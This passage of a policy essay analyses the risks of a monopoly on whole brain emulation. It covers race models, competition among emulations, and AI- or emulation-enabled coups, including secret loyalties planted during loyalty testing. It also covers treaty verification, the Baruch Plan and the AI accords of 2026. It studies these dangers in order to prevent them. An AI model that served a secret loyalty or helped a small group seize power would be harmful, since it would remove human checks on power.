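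The number µ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that skips every precaution gains one point. At µ = 1, that point lets the weakest possible team match the strongest, but at µ = 5 it closes only a fifth of the gap between them.

Suppose Calder has one rival, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both take every precaution, each has a 50% chance of winning and there is never a disaster. But if Calder lowers its safety to 82%, it wins 67% of the time, and its chance of winning without a disaster rises from 50% to 54%. The rival has the same incentive, so both keep cutting safety until a further cut would no longer improve their own chance of winning without a disaster.

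To find that point, lower one team's safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. On the other side, a disaster is now more likely by ε whenever it wins, which happens one time in n, so this costs it ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. For Calder and its rival, s is 50%. Half of all races end in disaster, and each team's chance of succeeding has fallen to 25%. Both would be better off with full precautions, but neither can rely on the other to take them.

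With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 20%, because a team that rarely wins is unlikely to suffer from its own recklessness. Greater hostility also lowers safety. If Calder and its rival halve their hostility to 0.5, both take every precaution and the risk disappears.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions when it is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, the teams' hostility to each other, so a leader with a close rival takes hardly any precautions. The table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas, for teams with maximum hostility.

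| Importance of ability (µ) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 17% | 39% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but full information can be safer than partial information when teams are less hostile. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's. Adding teams can also occasionally reduce the risk. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, if each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

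The lower rows probably describe emulation better. In the LessWrong memo's schedule for a world with advanced AI, the most tempting step to skip is the two to four months of tests on mice. If skipping every precaution saves four months, and differences in ability spread the projects' finishing dates over 20 months, then µ is 5. With public progress and maximum hostility, a leader two months ahead takes half the possible precautions, and one four months ahead takes them all. The loyalty tests described earlier would take only 11 days, so a project would gain little by skipping them.

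### What the race model assumes

The risk in the model comes mainly from the assumption that precautions slow a team down. A reader in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, suggests that teams may need to be safe in some respects to be effective at all. This objection is stronger for emulation than for AI, because an engineer emulated from a sloppy functional model would be unable to do engineering. It doesn't apply to precautions that protect outsiders, such as keeping emulations away from networks, since an emulation can work well without such protections.

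The model also assumes that any team can make itself completely safe by giving up enough speed, so a team with no rivals would do so and run no risk. In reality, a sole project might take all the time it wanted and still not find its mistakes. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the 2026 forum essay that doubted a project could stay secret, argues that a sealed-off group would probably be too isolated to solve the hardest safety problem, aligning advanced AI. GCHQ had the same difficulty on a smaller scale when it couldn't ask outsiders to attack its encryption method.

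More seriously for the question of monopoly, the only bad outcome in the model is an accident. If Calder wins without an accident and its directors then make themselves dictators, the model counts this as a success. Every race in the model also ends with one winner, however many teams enter, so the model can't be used to compare the safety of one holder with that of several. It supports merging the projects early, which Armstrong and colleagues consider the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. It gives much less support to a project that beats its rivals by five months, because that project has already taken the risks of racing.

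### Competition among emulations

Competition could also do harm after several projects have succeeded. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom warned that competition might gradually remove happiness, humour and even conscious experience from a population of emulations. He later used the phrase "Disneyland without children" for such a world, which would be rich but contain no one whose life we would value.

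This could happen because unrestricted copying pushes wages down to the price of computing, so an emulation that spends a tenth of its time on music can't pay for its hardware. Shulman adds that operators would be under enormous pressure to experiment with the software. If a change raises output but sometimes causes insanity or alters values, a group that refuses it may not survive beside groups that accept it. He also fears that colonists in space would spend almost all the resources they reached on faster colonisation, leaving little for lives worth living.

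Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015) records similar worries from Eckersley, the computer scientist who wrote about emulation with Sandberg. Competition might favour efficient emulations that always work and never play, or aggressive ones. It might also favour emulations that copy themselves as often as possible, which could come to own everything without violence.

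How urgent this is depends on how fast the population grows. If two groups start at equal size, and one spends all its income on new copies while the other keeps a tenth for pleasure, the second grows at nine-tenths of the rate of the first. After the first group has doubled 100 times, it outnumbers the second by about 1,000 to one. That takes less than six years if it doubles every three weeks, but a century if it doubles every year. While one emulation costs $40,000 an hour, there won't be a large population for competition to act on. Bayesian Investor (2017), a blogger who doesn't fear this outcome, suspects that people sometimes use it as an excuse to oppose Hanson's future of competing emulations.

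A sole holder would be free to ignore these pressures, but it might not want to. It could keep its most productive copies and delete the rest to make more money, and the result could be just as joyless. Its monopoly would also have to last as long as the pressures did, which means more or less for ever, since a one-year lead would only postpone the problem by a year.

For this reason Shulman looks to a singleton, or single world authority. Bostrom (2006) says in *What is a singleton?* that a good singleton could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve, though a singleton could also be bad or neutral. But such an authority wouldn't need to own the emulations, since it could license a hundred operators and forbid all of them to make dangerous changes. The danger from competition is therefore an argument for common rules, and for a monopoly only if nobody can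 enforce the rules without one.

### How many people does a coup need?

Would-be dictators have always depended on other people, who can refuse. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because commanders were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group no longer needs many people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

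Forethought's report names three things that would make such a coup more likely, all of which could apply to emulation. One is a workforce loyal to a single leader, which Calder would have if its directors chose and tested the volunteer for loyalty to themselves. Another is a secret loyalty. A technician who marks the loyalty tests could favour candidates devoted to him, and every later copy would share that devotion. The last is exclusive access to abilities that help with a coup, which a monopoly on emulation would provide by definition. Dividing emulation among several holders would end the exclusive access, but each holder's emulations could still be loyal to the wrong people.

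Copying can greatly affect whether anyone refuses to take part in a coup. Suppose a coup needs the obedience of 20 commanders, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 will obey is only about 1%. If the commanders are instead copies of one volunteer, made from the same saved state, and there is a 20% chance that this volunteer would refuse, the chance that all 20 will obey is 80%. The choice of volunteer would then be one of the most important political decisions in the country. A volunteer who would never obey an unlawful order would make a coup much harder than it is today, but people who want a coup would not choose her.

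Eckersley pointed out another way that copying concentrates power. At present, power depends partly on management skill, so a billionaire who leads badly will build a bad organisation and a good manager of modest means can sometimes build a powerful one. Copies of one emulation share a goal and need less management, so a thousand times the resources could give their owner a thousand times the capacity. He also worried that people with dangerous personality traits, such as sociopaths, might gain power this way.

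At the memo's prices, though, the first holder couldn't afford enough emulations to staff the police state that Shulman describes, and twenty emulations couldn't occupy a capital city without soldiers or robots. The more realistic danger in the early years is a coup inside one country by people who already have supporters in its army and use emulations to plan the coup and break into communications. If advanced AI exists by then, it would be cheaper and more plentiful than emulations for most of this work.

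### Rulers who never need a successor

A seizure of power would be much worse if nobody could ever reverse it. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Caplan considers whether a totalitarian government could last. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that Hitler's regime lasted less than 13 years, that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China became more normal after Mao. He asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

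Caplan argues that succession is a problem for totalitarian regimes because a regime lasts only if each generation of leaders believes in it as firmly as the last. While freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, and what those leaders see abroad may weaken their faith. He concludes that the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession, and the great political danger is movement towards world government.

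Emulation might solve it. If an emulation stays sane for as long as Hanson expects, an emulated ruler running at human speed could stay in power for centuries and then start again from a younger backup. But like any holder that restarts its workers, he would have to choose between risking a drift in his aims and forgetting what he has learned. He would also depend on whoever controls his computer, who could pause him, show him false reports or replace him with an earlier copy. He might put copies of himself in charge of the machine, but they would share his appetite for power, and each might think they should be the one who rules.

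War, resistance and failed succession have typically ended totalitarian states, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum. A ruler would therefore need a long life, a police force that never changes sides, and a military lead large enough that no foreign army could defeat him. An emulation monopoly might eventually provide all three, but the loyal police and the military lead would require far cheaper emulations than the first ones would be.

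One of Caplan's readers suggested that ancient Egypt shows how long a state can last when its people have nothing to compare it with. Egypt is a weak precedent for permanent rule because it went through about thirty dynasties. But it does support Caplan's view that outside examples matter, and a holder that left other countries alone would leave those examples in place.

According to Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He admitted that this involved a lot of guesswork, and the estimate covers the whole future, so it isn't the chance that an emulation monopoly would end in tyranny. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, another version of the forum overview, describes such outcomes as not particularly likely, because the regime would have to overcome serious technical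 problems as well as resistance at home and abroad. It adds that institutions built to control dangerous technologies could centralise power, which totalitarians might then capture. This risk applies to the licensing authority suggested above as much as to a private monopoly.

### Would several holders restrain each other?

Several holders protect against tyranny better than one only if they can stop one another from taking over. Suppose each potential holder has a 5% chance of being led by someone who would impose permanent tyranny on the world if they could. With one holder strong enough to do so, the risk of tyranny is 5%. With five holders, there is a 23% chance that at least one has such a leader. If the five then fight until one is left, and luck decides the winner, the risk of tyranny is again 5%, and there has also been a war. The risk would be higher if ruthless leaders were better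 at fighting. Five holders carry a lower risk of tyranny than one only if a tyrant among them has less than about a 22% chance of defeating the others.

Nuclear powers have restrained each other since 1949. Emulation could make this harder, because groups of emulations that fear each other may have reason to attack first, as Eckersley said in 2015, and the attacks could escalate in ways nobody planned. Restraint also depends on how fast the holders grow. If resources double every year, a holder that is six months behind can probably still deter the leader, but if they double every three weeks, the leader is soon too far ahead for anyone to deter.

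Having several holders would also do little to protect people living under a bad one. Five governments with copied police forces could produce five local tyrannies. But each would have neighbours, and in Caplan's account neighbours are part of why such regimes don't last.

### Should the methods be public?

The easiest way to have several holders is to publish the methods. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that openness would make emulation safer if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure.

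The condition matters because publishing the method doesn't mean publishing the emulations. If computers are secure, every owner keeps its own saved states and processors. Many organisations can then run emulations without being able to take anyone else's, so no small group has the technology to itself. If computers are insecure, the published code gives every thief something that the buyers of Calder's stolen file lacked, and thieves could then run stolen emulations on other people's machines.

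Eckersley and Sandberg mention some arguments that computers can be made secure, and so tentatively recommend open science and free, open-source software. But whether computers are secure enough could change over time. The first saved states would be too large for most thieves to move or run. If distillation later shrinks them, the published code would become much more useful to a thief, and nobody could withdraw it. A project deciding whether to publish therefore has to judge how secure computers will be when emulations are small.

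Openness also has mixed effects in the race model. It lets more teams enter and lets them learn more about each other, which usually raises the risk. But sharing discoveries may reduce hostility, which lowers the risk. If nobody knows any team's capability, five teams with a hostility of 0.4 run the same risk as two with a hostility of 1. If public methods added three teams to that two-team race, hostility would have to fall from 1 to 0.4 to keep the risk from rising.

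### Which facts would decide?

The case for a single project is strongest before the first human emulation works. It depends on how much time a project can save by skipping precautions, compared with how far the leader is ahead of its rivals. Work on mice should reveal this. If careful testing takes a few weeks and the leader is a year ahead, rivals do little harm. If it takes a year and the leader is a month ahead, merging the projects could prevent a disaster, provided the combined project knew how to use the extra time.

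The case for one holder gets weaker after the first success. Emulations already exist by then, so avoiding a race to build them matters less, and competition is likely to do harm slowly unless the economy doubles every few weeks. The danger of a coup grows as emulations become cheap enough to replace soldiers and officials, but it also depends on how the holder is governed. Almost any division of control would be safer than letting two directors choose the volunteer, mark the tests and give the orders. A monopoly looks less frightening if courts, a legislature and outside inspectors can each stop the emulations from running, though somebody would still have to prevent one group from taking control of all three.

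Whether several holders would be safer than one depends mostly on computer security and military defence. If owners can protect their files and machines, and a holder that attacks the others will probably lose, several holders are safer. If theft is easy and the first to strike usually wins, spreading the technology leads to more wars and crime and may end with a single ruler anyway.

Nobody can measure most of this yet. Based on the memo's figures for cost and speed, the safest sequence would be one careful project until emulation works, then shared control before emulations get cheap. But the project's leaders would have to give up a monopoly just as it was becoming valuable, with little reason to do so unless someone had bound them to it beforehand.

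## What agreements could prevent or govern a monopoly?

Countries that could each build emulations might all prefer a shared rule to a race and still end up racing, because whoever stops first loses if a rival carries on in secret. Suppose an agreement that holds is worth B to a country, and being beaten by a cheat would cost it L. If p is the chance that a rival could finish a secret project, the country gains by joining only if

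(1 − p)B > pL.

If losing to a side that cheats is nine times as bad as a working agreement is good, joining is worthwhile only if the chance of the other side cheating is below 10%. A promise won't bring the chance that low, so each side needs some way to see what the other is doing.

Countries considering an AI treaty have the same problem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. There have been no treaties on emulation, so the evidence comes from atomic energy, proposals for AI treaties and estimates of what a human scan would cost.

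### What could a secret project hide?

Much AI research is very hard to detect because it needs so little hardware. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of the innovations in two well-known AI models. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A human emulation project would be much harder to hide if the estimates behind the $4 billion scan are roughly right.

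| Sign | Scale | Who could mask it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast microscopes | 16,000 for a one-year scan | Hardly anyone |
| Wet laboratory | 1,000 to 2,000 staff, 1.2 million blocks of brain | A large drug company, in part |
| Storage | About 10 exabytes after compression | A cloud or AI company |
| Chips | 20,000 per emulation, drawing about 14 megawatts | An AI company |
| Experiments on learning rules | From 60 microscopes and five automated cell-culture systems | An ordinary biotech firm |

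The microscopes would be the clearest sign of the project. Manufacturers make only a few hundred comparable instruments a year worldwide, so the project would need its own factory, and its suppliers would see orders for thousands of lasers and cameras. The project could use fewer microscopes, but with 1,000 the scan would take 16 years.

A large AI company could easily explain why it had the chips, electricity and storage for an emulation. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellites can detect the construction of a data centre, and thermal images can show that it is running, but they are unlikely to reveal whether it is used for AI. They would be no better at distinguishing an emulation from an AI model on the same chips. An inspector with access to the machines would have a better chance, because an emulation can't use the specialised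 circuits that do most of an AI model's arithmetic, and its chips have to synchronise at every step of the simulation.

The same company would struggle to explain why it had a million blocks of human brain. A drug company might be able to explain having some of them, so a partnership between the two would be harder to spot than either alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several ways to find hidden data centres, such as suppliers' records, tamper-evident cameras, and checks of the building against its design to rule out secret rooms. Inspectors could use all of these on a scanning plant. In either case, they would be most likely to miss a well-hidden site whose staff are careful about security.

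Research on the functional model is the easiest part to conceal. A million measurements on cultured neurons would take about 60 microscopes, which wouldn't look unusual. If the project needed a hundred million measurements, it would take about 6,000 microscopes and be far more conspicuous. If a million measurements were enough, a country could work out the rules of learning without anyone noticing, and the first warning would come when it started to build a scanning plant.

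Scher also suggests gathering evidence from people, by interviewing researchers and rewarding whistleblowers. He cites an American programme for reporting financial crime that pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. He thinks tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI, whereas emulation has fewer than 500 specialists. One team holding two interviews a day could see all of them in a year. This advantage would shrink if AI systems did the research, because copies of software are harder to track than scientists.

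These methods have to work quickly. If inspectors have a 10% chance each month of finding a scanning plant, a 12-month scan has a 28% chance of finishing undetected. To get that below 10%, inspectors need about an 18% chance of finding the plant each month. Even at that rate, a three-month scan would finish undetected more than half the time, although its 64,000 microscopes should make it easier to find.

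### Who must agree, and what happens to a cheat?

Governments and researchers could respond in four main ways, which differ in how many parties they require and how strongly they would be enforced.

| Arrangement | Who must agree | How others find cheating | What happens to a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Projects and their funders | Funders check what researchers release | It loses its grants |
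| Licensing | Governments that host scanning plants or large data centres | Inspectors on site, records of tissue and chips | Fines, closure, prison |
| Moratorium | Every state that could pay for a scan | Any human scanning plant is a breach | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
| Jointly owned project | Every state that could build its own | Any plant outside the project is a breach | Expulsion, sanctions, possibly force |

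#### Publishing the methods

Open publication doesn't require anyone to stop their research, so it avoids most of the coordination problem. Funders could require emulation researchers to release their results within a day, as the public laboratories did in the Human Genome Project. But a company with $500 million of private money wouldn't depend on grants, so funders couldn't make it publish. It could also publish nearly everything but withhold one learning rule, and outsiders would have no way to know that it had found the rule.

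Publication is most useful against a monopoly on the functional model, because the model is knowledge that publication can share. It does much less against monopolies on the other ingredients, since a poor country that downloads the complete method still lacks a scanning plant and chips. Eckersley and Sandberg recommend openness only if owners can keep their computers secure.

#### Licensing scans and large runs

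A licensing system could leave animal research almost untouched, because a human brain is about 2,400 times the size of a mouse's. By the same estimates, 100 fast microscopes could scan a mouse brain in 24 days but would need 160 years for a human one. A government could therefore require a licence only for groups with more than 100 of these microscopes. It would have to lower the limit as microscopes got faster and watch for projects that spread their equipment over many sites.

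Running an emulation is harder to regulate with rules written for AI. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations and requires approval for runs above 10^22. Nobody trains an emulation in this sense, so it might fall outside both rules. If regulators counted the operations used to run one, an emulation running at normal speed would pass the approval threshold within three to nine hours and the ban threshold within 12 to 39 days. Regulators would then have to decide whether to switch off an emulated person who had reached a legal limit.

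The draft's limit on hardware suits emulation better. It forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site, and an emulation needs 20,000. But if distillation worked as well as its supporters hope, an emulation would need only 20 to 70 chips. An owner could then hide one about as easily as a small AI cluster, so regulators would lose track of emulations just as they became cheap enough to run in large numbers.

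Licensing can govern a monopoly even if it doesn't prevent one. A government could let Calder remain the only producer on condition that an independent inspector can speak to its emulations in private, and that no director both chooses the volunteer and marks the loyalty tests. Close supervision has a precedent in the United States, where the nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Calder might move to a country without such rules, so the countries with enough money and chips would need similar ones.

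#### A moratorium

A moratorium on human emulation would need the agreement of every state that could afford a scan. The progress that makes emulation feasible would also lower the price of scanning, so more states would have to agree and the moratorium would become harder to negotiate.

Private projects would mostly obey a ban. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. The same drop in emulation work would leave at most 50 specialists, too few to run a scanning plant. But a government that broke the ban could order its scientists to continue.

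If the ban covered only human scans, research on mice would bring every party closer to being able to break it. A country with a working functional model and 64,000 microscopes in storage could finish a scan about three months after deciding to cheat. Other countries would have to find and shut down the scanning plant in that time. Once the scan is complete, the saved brain state fits in a van, and nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted.

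Sanctions would probably work too slowly. Scher and colleagues would also let members disrupt forbidden projects directly, but in practice this could mean sabotage or an attack, which would risk war if the target were a nuclear power. Members might even hesitate to demand an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the host may not refuse, but Scher notes that no country has ever used this right.

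### The Baruch Plan

A jointly owned project would prevent a private or national monopoly by creating an international one. Governments came closest to trying this kind of joint ownership in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs.

A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal drew up the original scheme. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its main technical author. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, run or oversee the dangerous plants, license peaceful uses and inspect countries for secret work. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that the authority was also supposed to stay at the forefront of the science, because inspectors who only enforced rules wouldn't recognise new threats. The scheme relied on controlling materials rather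 than on secrecy, because knowing how to build a bomb is useless without uranium.

International ownership makes cheating easier to recognise. If countries may run their own nuclear plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to work out what each plant is for, whereas if only an international authority may run them, any other plant is a violation. The same would be true if an international emulation project owned every plant for scanning human brains.

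President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the original report left out the subject of punishment to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would begin to destroy its own bombs only after the system was in place.

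On 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and then discuss how to check compliance. He also refused to give up the veto. The Soviets, who had no bomb, argued that an international authority should come only after abolition, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have given up their bombs before they could check for Soviet ones, and under the American plan, the Soviets would have admitted foreign inspectors while their rival was still armed.

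Neither side changed its position in six months of talks. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN commission voted on 31 December 1946, and the plan was effectively dead early in 1947. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept working on bombs throughout the talks.

The Department of Energy's history suggests that a softer plan than Baruch's would also have failed. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control, and the aide concluded that even an end to American bomb production wouldn't persuade the Soviets to accept inspection. Summerscales reports, however, that the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the original report, which is some evidence that Baruch's penalties mattered.

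*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reviews this period for lessons about other technologies. According to Summerscales's summary, it concludes that states put their own security before cooperation and that secrecy can backfire by increasing mistrust. The Manhattan Project's wartime secrecy had already created some of this mistrust. A company or government that revealed a secret emulation project and then offered to share it would meet similar suspicion.

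An emulation treaty negotiated now would have one advantage over the Baruch Plan, because nobody yet has an emulation to give up before inspections begin. That advantage will disappear with the first success, when the holder will want inspections before it shares anything and its rivals will want it to share before they accept inspections.

Another risk to a joint project is that members may leave and use what they learned. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, regulates nuclear materials without owning them. It grew out of an American programme that shared nuclear know-how in exchange for promises not to build weapons. Summerscales lists France, India and Pakistan among the countries that took peaceful help and later armed themselves. Scientists from an emulation consortium could likewise take the functional model home. The consortium could reduce this risk by splitting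 the decryption keys for its saved states among its members, so that no member could run them alone, but a former member could still scan its own volunteers.

### Inspectors who forget

Stalin and his successors strongly resisted inspections by Western countries, and any government might worry that inspectors will learn more than they need to check that it is keeping the treaty. Shulman suggests that emulations could solve this problem. In his scheme, two rival states each supply copies of an emulation they trust, and the copies work in joint teams. They run inside open-source software that protects them from tampering, and all see the same sensor feeds. Any copy can raise the alarm without the others' permission.

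The inspection teams could go almost anywhere because they could take out almost no information. Their messages would be public and too short to hide much. For example, a team that reported only "compliant" or "not compliant" each week could smuggle out at most one eleven-letter word a year, and only by raising false alarms. The operators would also regularly restore the inspectors to a state saved before their visits, which would erase their memories of any military secrets. Useful clues would be lost too, so a team might not notice that a wall had moved since its last visit unless the software kept a sealed record for the next team.

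It is also hard to decide where to run the inspectors. Each needs about 20,000 chips, which the host could tamper with if they were on its territory. If they were elsewhere, the sensor feeds would have to leave the country, which the host wants to avoid. Shulman relies on the protective software to solve this, but both sides would also have to trust the hardware. Computing costs are more manageable, at about $640,000 for two emulations that each spend 40 hours on an inspection at five times human speed.

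The scheme is circular as a way to prevent the first monopoly, because a treaty governing emulation would need trusted emulations on both sides before it could work. At first only the holder has any. Its rival could offer a volunteer, but the holder would scan her brain and supply the functional model, so the rival couldn't be sure that the inspector was still loyal. The scheme is better suited to keeping the peace between several established holders. A joint project might also prepare for it by scanning one volunteer from each member state and letting every member examine the software.

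AI might avoid the circularity. Scher proposes that AI systems read a laboratory's code and experiment logs and report only findings about compliance, so that human inspectors never see the trade secrets. Like Shulman's inspectors, these systems could forget what they read, but they wouldn't require an emulation. The two sides would still have to agree on an AI that neither had sabotaged, and they would need proof that it had examined all of the real code. Scher treats both problems as unsolved.

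### Present law and the accords of 2026

Probably no law or treaty mentions whole brain emulation by name, but general laws would still apply to some of the work. In most countries, destroying a living person's brain would count as killing them even if they had consented, so a lawful project would probably have to start with someone who had just died. The law would offer little protection to the emulation, which courts might well treat as a file that its owner may copy and delete.

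The AI agreements of 2026 show how fast governments and companies can act when a technology alarms them. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's term for AI). The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Officials and companies set the first deadlines on 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

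If they keep to those dates, they will have basic standards about four months after signing. A similar accord on emulation could therefore take effect even if the leading project were only five months ahead. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency opened 11 years after Baruch's speech.

The accord was agreed quickly partly because it isn't legally binding. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it imposes no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. Trump called it "morally binding". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that federal officials are also considering how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies, so a company that caused harm could still be taken to court. But to keep its monopoly on a technology worth trillions, a project could break a voluntary promise and perhaps lose only some of its reputation.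 A company could also argue that the accord doesn't apply to brain emulations, because it covers frontier AI models.

Talks between the United States and China have moved more slowly and produced less. In September the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue on AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The dialogue is supposed to cover methods for testing advanced models and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel could help after an emulation escaped or someone stole one, but it would do little to expose a secret project, because the country running the project would have to report itself.

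When Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might restrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That same week, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Washington can impose export controls without China's agreement, and they would make it harder for China to run emulations. But they also give China more reason to build its own chips. If it did, a treaty would be harder to verify, because the new factories would be outside the supply chain that other countries can monitor.

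Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But a government could put an emulated general in command of its weapons and claim that a human was involved, and its rival could not cite an agreed definition to dispute this.
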